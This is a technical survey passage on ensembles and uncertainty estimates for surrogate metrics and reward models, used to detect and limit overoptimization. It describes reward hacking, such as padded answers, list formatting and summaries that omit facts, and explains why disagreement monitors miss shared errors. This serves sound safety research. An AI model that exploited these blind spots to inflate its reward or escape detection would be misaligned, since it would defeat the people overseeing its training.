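An *ensemble* is a set of surrogates trained to predict the same metric. When their scores for an output differ, at least one surrogate must be wrong. Comparing the scores takes very little computation and no measurements of the true metric, which may be scarce, so a training program can compute the disagreement on every output it produces. The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement rises when the surrogates become unreliable.

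### Making the members differ

Two surrogates trained in exactly the same way would give the same scores, so the members of an ensemble must be trained differently. The simplest way is to vary the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Another is *bootstrapping*, which gives each member its own dataset, drawn at random with replacement from the original. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses bootstrapping in a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning. Each bootstrapped dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, so the members differ more but each learns from less. To avoid this loss of data, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) varied only the seed.

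Reward models usually start from a pretrained language model, so ensemble members can also differ in their pretraining. Members that share a pretrained model start with the same internal representation of text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members shared it.

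Repeated pretraining takes a lot of compute. In the ensembles that need the least compute, all members share one network and differ only in a small output layer, or *head*. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) put ten heads on a two-billion-parameter model, which took up about 9 GB, compared with roughly 90 GB for ten separate reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three heads on a shared network of 1.3 billion parameters led to about the same final quality as three full reward models. However, heads can only use what the shared network represents, so they are likely to share errors.

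### From several scores to one

For K members with scores ê₁ to ê_K on the same output, the mean and the spread are

m = (ê₁ + … + ê_K)/K

s = √(Σ(êₖ − m)² / (K − 1))

Some researchers divide by K or use the variance s² instead. If the surrogate predicts several numbers at once, such as the coordinates of a robot's next position, the squared distance between predictions replaces the squared difference.

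Reward models are trained only on differences between responses to the same prompt, so each ensemble member can add its own constant to every score. If two members differ only in that one scores every response 5 points higher, their spread is 3.5 even though they rank the responses identically. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by adding a small multiple of (ê(x, z₁) + ê(x, z₂))² to the training loss, which centres each pair of scores on zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. One can also compute the spread of the difference between two responses' scores, where the constants cancel.

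The spread can serve as an alarm or become part of the training signal. Training on the mean m dilutes one member's error without removing it. Training on the minimum is stricter, because the minimum overestimates an output only if every member does. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the spread from the mean, giving m − λs. Coste and colleagues subtract a multiple of the variance instead.

Here is an invented example with three surrogates for PESQ and three denoised recordings. The last column uses λ = 1.

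| Recording | Real PESQ | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 4.4, 2.9, 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| C | 1.8 | 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

All three members correctly give A a high score. Their scores for B differ widely, and the first member's is far too high. The mean puts B slightly above A, while the minimum and the penalized mean put it well below. All three members score C, the worst recording, too high, and it comes first under every rule. A and C have the same spread, 0.1, so no value of λ can put A above C. An alarm based on the spread would flag only B.

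### Why disagreement might reveal drift

The argument for using disagreement as a warning has three premises:

1. The members' scores differ on outputs for which training data are lacking.
2. The surrogate's serious errors occur on those outputs.
3. Optimization does not favour errors that the members share.

If the first two are true, disagreement should rise as optimization moves into regions where the surrogate is wrong. People often also conclude that the scores are reliable as long as disagreement stays low, which requires the third to be true as well.

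We can expect ensemble members to disagree on unfamiliar outputs because training pulls them towards the same answers where there are data, but leaves their scores elsewhere to depend partly on the seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern. On held-out comparisons of summaries, their 25 largest reward models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for models with the same pretraining. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since the best few of 16 summaries may be almost equally good.

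Disagreement also grew during optimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pairs of reward models ranked the language model's current summaries less similarly as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the variance among five reward models nearly tripled when a language model was trained on their mean reward.

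The starting level of disagreement is harder to interpret. When Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, the variance was much higher before optimization began. High disagreement can therefore come from noisy labels as well as missing data, so only a change from its initial level suggests drift.

### Testing disagreement against actual error

The most direct test is to measure the surrogate's true error and check whether disagreement follows it. Lu, Ball and colleagues did this in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using surrogates that predict how a simulated robot will move. In offline model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns the surrogate from recorded movements, then trains a controller inside it without using the real simulator. The controller can exploit the surrogate's errors much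 as a denoiser can exploit those of a learned copy of PESQ.

They ran two tests on two robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. The first used recordings from controllers that had not supplied the training data. For the second, they trained controllers inside the surrogate with no penalty for uncertainty, chose those whose performance the surrogate overestimated most, and replayed their actions in the real simulator. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation, which is interpreted like Kendall's tau, between each measure and the true prediction error.

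| Test | Largest difference between members | Ensemble standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, other recordings | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| HalfCheetah, exploitative controllers | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Hopper, other recordings | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hopper, exploitative controllers | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The "ensemble standard deviation" here also includes the noise each member predicts, so the largest difference between members measures disagreement more directly. Both measures did well on unfamiliar recordings. With exploitative controllers, which are closer to the conditions where drift occurs, they did about as well on Hopper but much worse on HalfCheetah.

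Lu and colleagues also tested whether disagreement could identify the steps with the largest errors. Ensemble members disagreed more on a randomly chosen step from the worst 1% than on a randomly chosen other step 93% of the time. However, because the other steps were 99 times as common, average precision (the share of flagged steps that are in the worst 1%, averaged over alarm thresholds) was only 0.26. Such an alarm would help someone choose which outputs to check, but most of its warnings would be false.

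Disagreement identified steps with large errors better than it identified steps far from the training data. The corresponding probability was 90% for the tenth of steps with the largest errors and 77% for the most distant tenth. Lu and colleagues found that the surrogate could predict accurately far from its data, and that its errors came in spikes that did not necessarily grow with distance. The first two premises are therefore only roughly true, but their conclusion, that disagreement follows error, held fairly well in these experiments.

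A newer test is less encouraging. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) trained three predictors on the output of a fixed image-recognition network for a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block. When the predictors predicted one step ahead under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between their disagreement and their error in physical position was 0.56. When they predicted many steps ahead from their own earlier predictions, the correlation fell almost to chance level.

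Khan and Šiljak then changed the conditions partway through a run. On a slippery floor, where the block kept sliding after a push, the error rose to 2.79 times its usual value while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery-floor runs. A change in lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

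They attribute this to the predictors using the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes. The images contained evidence of the slippery floor, but no member used it, so it could not make their predictions disagree. Ensembles with more varied seeds would have the same problem. The three members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the original model, so the exact correlations may not carry over. But Khan and Šiljak reproduced the key finding, that the predictor does not use the block's response, on the original model.

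The decline over many steps is more relevant to ordinary drift than the slippery floor is, because a slippery floor changes what the surrogate is meant to predict, whereas drift changes the outputs. Khan and Šiljak describe a possible cause of the decline, which Berger and colleagues found in another kind of learned simulator. The simulated trajectory was drawn back towards familiar states, where the ensemble members agreed, while the real one went elsewhere, so disagreement shrank as the error grew.

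### Disagreement among reward models

There is less direct evidence for language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, who found that an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model.

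*RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two methods that need only one model, random dropout and a Bayesian output layer. One ensemble has 20 heads on a shared language model. The other has eight *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change the behaviour of every layer. Each method gives a response a score and a margin of error. If the ranges for two responses do not overlap, the method counts as confident about which is better. A good method is often confident when it is right and rarely confident when it is wrong.

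The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 heads on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Models already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs did better than general language models, especially with methods that left the language model fixed. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

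Ensembles therefore had no consistent advantage to justify their extra computation. But these tests used a fixed benchmark of responses and did not involve optimizing a language model against any of the reward models. A method could do well on the benchmark and still give no warning of errors that appear only in outputs produced by optimization.

### Ensembles as a defence

The third premise concerns those errors. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that use ensembles to prevent overoptimization, beginning with two in 2023.

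Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five reward models. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the reward models trained on its labels had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the language model had 1.4 billion. They ran the experiments both with correct labels and with a quarter of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement between human labelers.

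In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model, and by about 75% with flipped labels. The gold score did not decline when the ensemble's scores were combined using the minimum or the penalized mean, even with 12,500 responses per prompt. It did decline with the plain mean when labels were flipped.

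Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalized mean reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, while ensembles of three did worse. Most reasonable penalties on the variance worked.

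These results support the third premise, but the set-up favoured it. The flipped labels were random, whereas people's mistakes often have a pattern, such as a preference for long answers. Every ensemble member trained on human labels can learn the same pattern.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a more cautious conclusion. They trained reward models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters for three tasks: summarizing online posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are faithful to the source. A larger reward model judged the results. In the post-summary task, an ensemble of five of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 summaries. The table shows how often the larger model preferred that choice to a summary from the starting model.

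| Rule | Members with the same pretraining | Members with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus spread | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

A single reward model averaged 85.3%. Combining reward models with different pretraining improved the results of every aggregation rule, and mattered more than the choice of rule. The plain mean did best here, though the minimum and the penalized mean were slightly better with the smallest reward models. A useful ensemble therefore does not always benefit from a penalty on disagreement.

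In reinforcement learning, using an ensemble reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to summarize posts, using as the reward the mean score from five of their smallest reward models, each with different pretraining. As they loosened the KL penalty from 0.5 to 0.03, the judge's average score rose from −0.96 to −0.34. At 0.01, it fell to −0.82, compared with a fall to −1.78 with a single reward model.

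The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they used a different language model as the judge.

### Errors that members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found five changes in the outputs that ensembles failed to prevent. The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. News summaries, which were rewarded for accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that states fewer facts has fewer chances to be wrong, so every ensemble member gave these summaries higher scores.

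An error can persist in the ensemble mean even if only some of the models share it. Lists became common when optimizing against three of the five reward models individually, but not the other two, and they also became common when optimizing against the mean of all five.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members disagree most about borderline cases. Optimization can move outputs far from these cases, where all the members extend the same pattern in the same wrong way. One such pattern comes from the preference data for post summaries, in which people slightly preferred longer summaries.

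A simple calculation shows how this can defeat a penalty on disagreement. Suppose an answer's true quality equals its length x up to one page, then falls, so that it is 2 − x for longer answers. All the training answers are shorter than a page. Three surrogates learn nearly the right rule for them: 0.95x, x and 1.05x. At three pages, they predict 2.85, 3.00 and 3.15, while the true quality is −1. The spread is 0.05x, so it has tripled since one page, and an alarm might notice. But the penalized score is

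m − λs = x(1 − 0.05λ)

which keeps rising with length for any λ below 20. The spread measures how much the members' slopes differ, and that is small compared with the error they have in common.

Penalizing disagreement also changes which errors the optimizer can exploit. Suppose that 1% of candidates are overrated by one ensemble member and 0.1% are overrated by all of them. A strong penalty removes the first kind from the top of the ranking, so the top-ranked candidate is of the second kind whenever one is present. The chance of that is about 10% with 100 candidates and 63% with 1,000, so the ensemble only postpones the problem until the search is large enough to find the shared errors. The third premise is therefore false as a general claim, because optimization selects for anything that raises the combined score, and shared errors raise it most reliably.

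The same selection makes the spread less useful as a warning. With flipped labels, Coste and colleagues found that the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on the ensemble mean, but only by about 20% when they penalized the variance. A steady spread under such a penalty may only mean that the penalty is working. A member left out of the training signal can still serve as a control, like the second surrogate in the drug-design experiments.

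### What more members can and cannot fix

The difference between two surrogates' scores, as shown earlier, leaves out any error they share. Afrin and Shihab calculate the effect for an ensemble of K. Let c be the shared error and uₖ each member's own. If all of these errors are independent of one another and average zero, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

average of s² = Var(u)

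Adding members to an ensemble reduces the part of the mean's error that comes from the members' individual errors, but not the part that comes from errors they share. The spread depends only on the individual errors, so it can be low when the mean is badly wrong and high when the mean is accurate. For example, twenty members with independent errors of about 0.5 have a spread of about 0.5, but their mean is typically off by only 0.11.

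If ρ is the correlation between two members' errors, an ensemble of K reduces the variance of the error only as much as

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent members would. With ρ = 0.5, five members are worth 1.7 independent ones and twenty are worth 1.9. No number of members is worth more than two.

This also applies to the optimizer's curse. Afrin and Shihab prove nearly the same bound on the champion's average overstatement as the earlier one, with σ replaced by the typical error of the ensemble's mean. For 100 candidates and members with a typical error of 0.1, the bound is 0.30 for one surrogate and 0.14 for five independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the bound for five is 0.24, and it stays above 0.21 no matter how many members are added.

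*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a similar result for language models trained with a KL penalty. When a language model is trained optimally on the mean score of K reward models, its true reward approaches a limit as K grows, with a gap proportional to 1/√K. The limit is the true reward it would get from training on the average score of all the reward models that the same procedure could have produced. The ensemble solves the problem if that average equals the true reward, but if the average is biased, adding reward models only brings the result closer to what training on the biased average would give.

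Even without bias, the guarantee is weak when optimization is strong. In the worst case, the bound contains a factor of exp(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest possible score and β is the weight of the KL penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is almost 5 billion.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the shared error. Let e be the true metric, c the shared error, and h any function of the output that averages zero over the candidates. If the true metric were e + h and the shared error c − h, every member would give exactly the same scores. For example, the scores for recording C are equally consistent with a true PESQ of 1.8 or of 3.6.

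### Measuring the shared error

Detecting an error that ensemble members share requires outside information, such as spot-checks of the true metric. If the true metric can be measured exactly, one can subtract it from each member's score on the same current outputs and check whether the errors are correlated. A high correlation means the ensemble provides little protection and its spread does not capture most of the error.

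If a human rater scores one response too low, every member of the ensemble appears to have overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that such noise looks exactly like a shared error but does not change the ensemble's spread. They solve this by taking two independent ratings of each output and subtracting each from the ensemble's mean score, which gives two estimates of the same error. The raters' separate noise averages out in the covariance between these estimates, leaving the variance of the ensemble's own error.

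This requires the reward model's scores and the ratings to be on a common scale, and the raters' errors to be independent. The errors are not independent if, for example, two raters both prefer long answers. Afrin and Shihab suggest using sources as different as possible, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate language model.

Spot-checks should include both the outputs with the widest spread and some high-scoring outputs on which the members agree. A wide spread means at least one member must be wrong about the output. But checking only those outputs would miss ones like recording C, which had the highest score and one of the smallest spreads.

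## Uncertainty and distance estimates from a single surrogate

Training an ensemble multiplies the compute a surrogate needs, and the members may still share an error. Several methods that need less compute use a single surrogate to estimate how far to trust each of its scores. To see where they fail, suppose a surrogate trained on ordinary prose predicts the ratings people give to a chatbot's answers. One new answer is a poem, unlike anything in the training data, but the surrogate happens to score it correctly. Another reads like any other answer but gives a wrong date. The surrogate never learned to check dates, and it scores this answer two points too high. An ideal method would flag the answer with the wrong date but not the poem.

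### Four kinds of estimate

A surrogate can learn to predict the size of its own error. It outputs a variance v along with the score ê, and training minimizes

(e − ê)²/(2v) + ½ log v

A larger v reduces the loss from errors but increases the logarithm term, so the best v is the average squared error on similar outputs. With plenty of data, most of that error is label noise, such as disagreement between raters. *RewardUQ* accordingly treats this method as a measure of noise, separate from epistemic uncertainty. Where there are no labels, the formula doesn't push v to be large, and the network extrapolates it. The method requires only one extra output from the network.

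Bayesian estimates reflect how much the surrogate's weights could change while still fitting the data. Exact calculation is impractical for a large network. The *Laplace approximation* treats the plausible weights as a Gaussian centred on the fitted ones, and for reward models it often covers only the last layer. If h is the list of internal features that the network passes to that layer, the uncertainty is

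u = √(hᵀ H⁻¹ h), with H = λI + Σ wᵢ dᵢ dᵢᵀ

Here dᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in training comparison i. The weight wᵢ is largest when the surrogate scores the two about equally, and λ expresses a prior preference for small model weights. The estimate is small in directions that the training data cover well and large in directions they barely cover. *RewardUQ* leaves out the wᵢ to save computation, so its estimate depends only on the features in the training data, not on their labels. The method needs one more pass over the training data and, for 4,096 features, a matrix of about 17 million entries.

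*Dropout* switches off a random share p of the features each time the surrogate scores an output, and the spread of K such scores is the estimate. Scoring takes K passes, although the network computes the features only once if dropout applies just before the last layer. If that layer is a weighted sum with weights aⱼ, and the remaining features are rescaled as usual, the standard deviation is

√(p/(1 − p)) · √(Σ aⱼ² hⱼ²)

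This formula does not include the amount of training data, so two surrogates with the same weights have the same spread, even if one was trained on a thousand times as much data.

A more direct method measures how far an output's features lie from those of the training data. The usual choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*,

D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features over a reference set of outputs. The covariance makes unusual combinations count. Suppose length and number of facts each have a standard deviation of 1 in the training answers, with a correlation of 0.9. An answer 1.5 above average on both is at a distance of 1.5. A padded answer, 1.5 above average in length and 1.5 below in facts, is at 6.7. Mittag and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ when the covariance is hard to invert, and they warn that the method assumes a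 roughly elliptical cloud of features. It costs one pass over the reference set.

*Conformal prediction* uses a surrogate's errors on held-out outputs to build an interval around a new estimate. The method measures the true metric e on n outputs that the surrogate did not train on, sorts the errors |e − ê| from smallest to largest, and takes q, the error at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 held-out outputs and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest error. The interval ê ± q for a new output contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds for any surrogate and any distribution of errors, provided the new output comes from the same source as the held-out ones. The main drawback is that the true metric must be measured on all n held-out outputs.

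In this basic form every interval has the same width, so the width can't show which scores to distrust. Dividing each held-out error by some other estimate u before sorting gives the interval ê ± qu, which is wider where u is larger.

### The poem and the wrong date

As a numerical example of these differences, suppose the surrogate has a single feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over 100 training answers, and its score equals that feature. The ratings contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The poem's feature value, surrogate score and true score are all 5. The answer with the wrong date has a feature value and surrogate score of 0.5, but its true score is −1.5.

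| | Poem | Wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Dropout with p = 0.1 | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 0.5 |
| Conformal half-width, 90% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The predicted variance for the poem assumes that the network extrapolates the noise level unchanged. Laplace, dropout and distance all give the poem ten times the uncertainty of the wrong date, so an alarm based on any of them falsely flags the poem and misses the wrong date. Predicted variance and the basic conformal interval treat the two answers alike, so they correctly pass the poem but also miss the wrong date. Scaling the conformal interval by distance is worse, because it narrows the interval around the wrong date.

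A false alarm on the poem is tolerable if it only leads someone to check an answer that is fine. The missed error is more serious. None of these estimates can detect a flaw that doesn't show up in the surrogate's features or in the labels of similar outputs. Mittag and colleagues found a similar limitation in a simulated moon lander. Their detectors easily caught corrupted observations but had difficulty with delayed ones, which are ordinary observations that arrive at the wrong time.

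Predicted variance does better if the training data contain some wrong dates and the raters noticed them. Suppose one in ten similar answers has a wrong date and loses two points for it. The wider spread of ratings raises the predicted standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.6. The surrogate still cannot distinguish the answers with wrong dates, so it flags all the similar answers, including the nine in ten whose dates are correct.

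### When the surrogate chooses the outputs

The conformal guarantee relies on a new output coming from the same source as the n held-out ones, so that its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions when all the errors are sorted. An optimizer breaks this symmetry because a large positive error makes an output more likely to be chosen. This is why the conformal ranges in Ma and Zhao's experiments held for random candidates but could fail for almost every champion.

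*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) corrects the interval for a new design to account for *feedback covariate shift*. In this kind of shift, the training data determine which outputs the designer tests next, while the relation between an output and its true score stays the same.

1. Propose a value for the design's unknown true score, and add the design with that value to the n training examples.
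2. For each of the n + 1 examples, fit a surrogate to the other n and record its error on the one left out.
3. Weight each error by the probability that the design procedure, run on those other n examples, would produce the left-out output, divided by that output's probability under the training distribution.
4. Keep the proposed value if the design's own error is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of all the errors.

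The values that remain form the interval. Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which all the weights are equal. The weighted interval contains the true score at least 90% of the time, for any surrogate and any amount of training data, as long as the procedure never proposes a design that the training distribution could not have produced. The 90% is an average over training sets and designs, so it does not apply to each design separately.

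The method suits design problems because the designer chose the procedure and often knows both probabilities. Fannjiang and colleagues demonstrated it on brightness measurements for all 8,192 combinations of two parent fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. They fitted surrogates to between 96 and 384 of these measurements and sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λê). At λ = 0 the designs are random, and a higher λ favours designs with higher predictions. They recommend comparing the intervals at several settings of λ to find one with high predictions and not too much uncertainty.

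The grid of possible brightness values had 111 points. With 96 training examples, a direct calculation would require fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 surrogates for one design. For ridge regression and Gaussian processes, 97 fits are enough because the prediction changes linearly with the proposed brightness value. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, but one can instead hold back some labelled data, fit the surrogate once to the rest, and weight the held-out errors by a single ratio of probabilities.

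Strong optimization makes even this version expensive. If the design's own weight exceeds 10% of the total, step 4 can never reject a value, and the interval is infinite. For the champion of N random candidates, the ratio of probabilities is

N u^(N−1)

where u is now the share of candidates that score below it. This is close to N at the very top, while the ratios of random held-out outputs average 1. A finite interval for every champion of a pool of 100 therefore takes roughly 900 held-out labels. For a language model at a KL divergence of 10, a typical response is about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the starting model, which implies about 200,000 labels.

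With enough labels, the weights can respond to the wrong date because they depend on the probability of the whole answer, not on the surrogate's features. If training makes wrong dates more common, held-out answers with wrong dates get more weight, and the interval widens. This works only if some of the held-out answers have wrong dates.

### Calibrated intervals for reward models

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, combine a learned estimate of noise with conformal calibration. Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles of the rating a response would get, and uses the median as its score. For quantile level τ, with prediction q̂ and actual rating e, the training loss is

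τ · max(0, e − q̂) + (1 − τ) · max(0, q̂ − e)

At τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes predicting too low nine times as heavily as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that 90% of ratings fall below. The interval for a response is the shortest stretch of m consecutive gaps between quantiles, with m chosen so that 90% of held-out ratings fall inside their intervals. The interval's width is the uncertainty estimate, and computing it takes only one pass through the model.

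They tested it on three datasets with numerical ratings, holding back 20% of the training data for calibration. Each method ranked the test responses by uncertainty and kept the more certain half. The table gives R² on that half.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
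| Standard conformal | 0.378 | 0.609 | 0.866 |
| Conformal with predicted quantiles | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

Their model ranked first on every dataset, though its lead over the best alternative was small on the first two. Standard conformal prediction did little better than choosing at random, as one would expect if its intervals have nearly equal widths. Each method also makes its own predictions, so a higher R² may come from better predictions as well as better uncertainty estimates.

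This test measures error on the half of the responses a method is most certain about, while optimization depends on the few with the highest scores. A method can therefore do well on the test by being certain about responses of similar quality. On UltraFeedback, keeping the ensemble's most certain half instead of a random half cut the mean squared error from 1.481 to 0.473, but raised R² only from 0.563 to 0.632. Together, these figures imply that the variance of the true ratings in the half it kept was less than 40% of the variance in a random half.

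Pan and colleagues want to use the intervals in GRPO, which can amplify a single inflated reward. They illustrate this with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A good response scores 8 and a padded one scores 20, which pulls the group's mean up to 9. After GRPO standardizes the rewards, the good response has a negative value (−0.15) and the padded one a large positive value (1.66). Their remedy multiplies each value by

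S/(S + Nᵢ)

where S is the estimated variance of true quality within the group and Nᵢ is the noise variance implied by the response's interval. A response with a very wide interval then has almost no influence. The published formula for Nᵢ divides the full width of the interval by 1.64 and squares the result. For Gaussian noise it should divide by twice that, so it overstates the noise variance fourfold.

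Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments use fixed datasets, and they leave broader tests in reinforcement learning to future work. They also acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses could make the intervals unreliable, because the calibration data come from the training distribution. The padded response in their illustration has a wide interval, but the quantile loss does not ensure wide intervals for kinds of responses that are missing from the training data.

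### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

An uncertainty estimate can help decide which outputs to check even if it is sometimes wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used one to divide comparisons between a fast reward model and DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. DeepSeek-R1 was much more accurate on hard comparisons but too slow to use for every comparison.

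Their reward model takes two responses and predicts which is better. This avoids the arbitrary constant in ordinary reward scores. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on 6,766 human comparisons. The uncertainty comes from a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, so that distances between features better reflect distances between inputs. The last layer approximates a Gaussian process, and

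u = √(1 + λ φᵀ Σ φ)

where φ is a set of random features calculated from the network's last internal layer and Σ is a covariance matrix fitted in one extra pass over the training data. The value is near 1 for familiar pairs and grows for unfamiliar ones. The model divides its predicted preference by u, which moves uncertain predictions towards an even chance. Xu and colleagues deliberately leave label noise out of u, because a judge cannot settle a comparison on which people themselves disagree.

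They tested it on RewardBench, with 2,985 pairs, and RM-Bench, with 11,943 pairs designed to expose a preference for style over content. They sent pairs with u above a threshold to the judge. As a control, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

| Benchmark | Share sent to judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
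| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

Without the judge, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. The judge alone reached 92.3% and 88.1%, respectively. On RewardBench, 1,270 judge calls therefore gave most of the accuracy gain of 2,985 calls.

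The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs, but selecting pairs by uncertainty still gave higher accuracy than selecting them at random when both took about the same time. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

The remaining errors resemble the wrong-date example. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to the judge raised this to 65.3%, but the judge alone scored 78.9%. The 13.6-point gap comes from pairs the reward model was certain about, on which the judge would have done better. A method that measures unfamiliarity should not be expected to flag a familiar, attractive style.

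Xu and colleagues then trained a language model with this combination, comparing four responses to each prompt. At the lowest threshold, they sent 18.3% of comparisons to the judge. The trained model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when the judge received a similar number of randomly chosen comparisons and 28.1% with no judge. Differences this small could easily change if the training were repeated. On MT-Bench, another test of open-ended answers, random selection did slightly better at one of the three thresholds.

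At a threshold of 1.35, about a quarter of the pairs in each benchmark went to the judge, but only 6.6% of the comparisons during training did. The language model's own responses were evidently more like the reward model's training data than the benchmark pairs were. Plotting the share of comparisons sent to the judge during training would help detect outputs unlike that data, with little extra work.

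### Outliers in a compressed feature space

Distance works as a warning only if the features leave out differences that do not matter. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model for this purpose. It compresses each response into a short list of numbers, with some random noise added, and calculates the score from that list. For a preferred response z₁ and a rejected one z₂, training maximizes

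log σ(ê(x, z₁) − ê(x, z₂)) − β(KL₁ + KL₂)

The first term is the usual one for reward models. KL₁ and KL₂ measure how far each response's compressed representation is from a fixed standard Gaussian. Keeping information about a response raises this penalty, so the model learns to keep only what helps predict preferences. This is called an *information bottleneck*.

In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, optimizing against an ordinary reward model eventually lowered the gold score, and lowered it more when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With InfoRM, the gold score kept rising in both cases.

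Miao and colleagues also found that exploitative responses tended to lie far from the starting model's responses in the compressed space. To compute their warning signal, the Cluster Separation Index, they group the current responses into clusters Cᵢ, measure the distance dᵢ from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model, and sum |Cᵢ| · dᵢ over the clusters, where |Cᵢ| is the number of responses in the cluster. When they optimized a model against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. They used InfoRM only to monitor that run, so the method can monitor training against a different surrogate. Each check requires generating and encoding responses to a set of test prompts, and Miao and colleagues list the resulting delay as a limitation.

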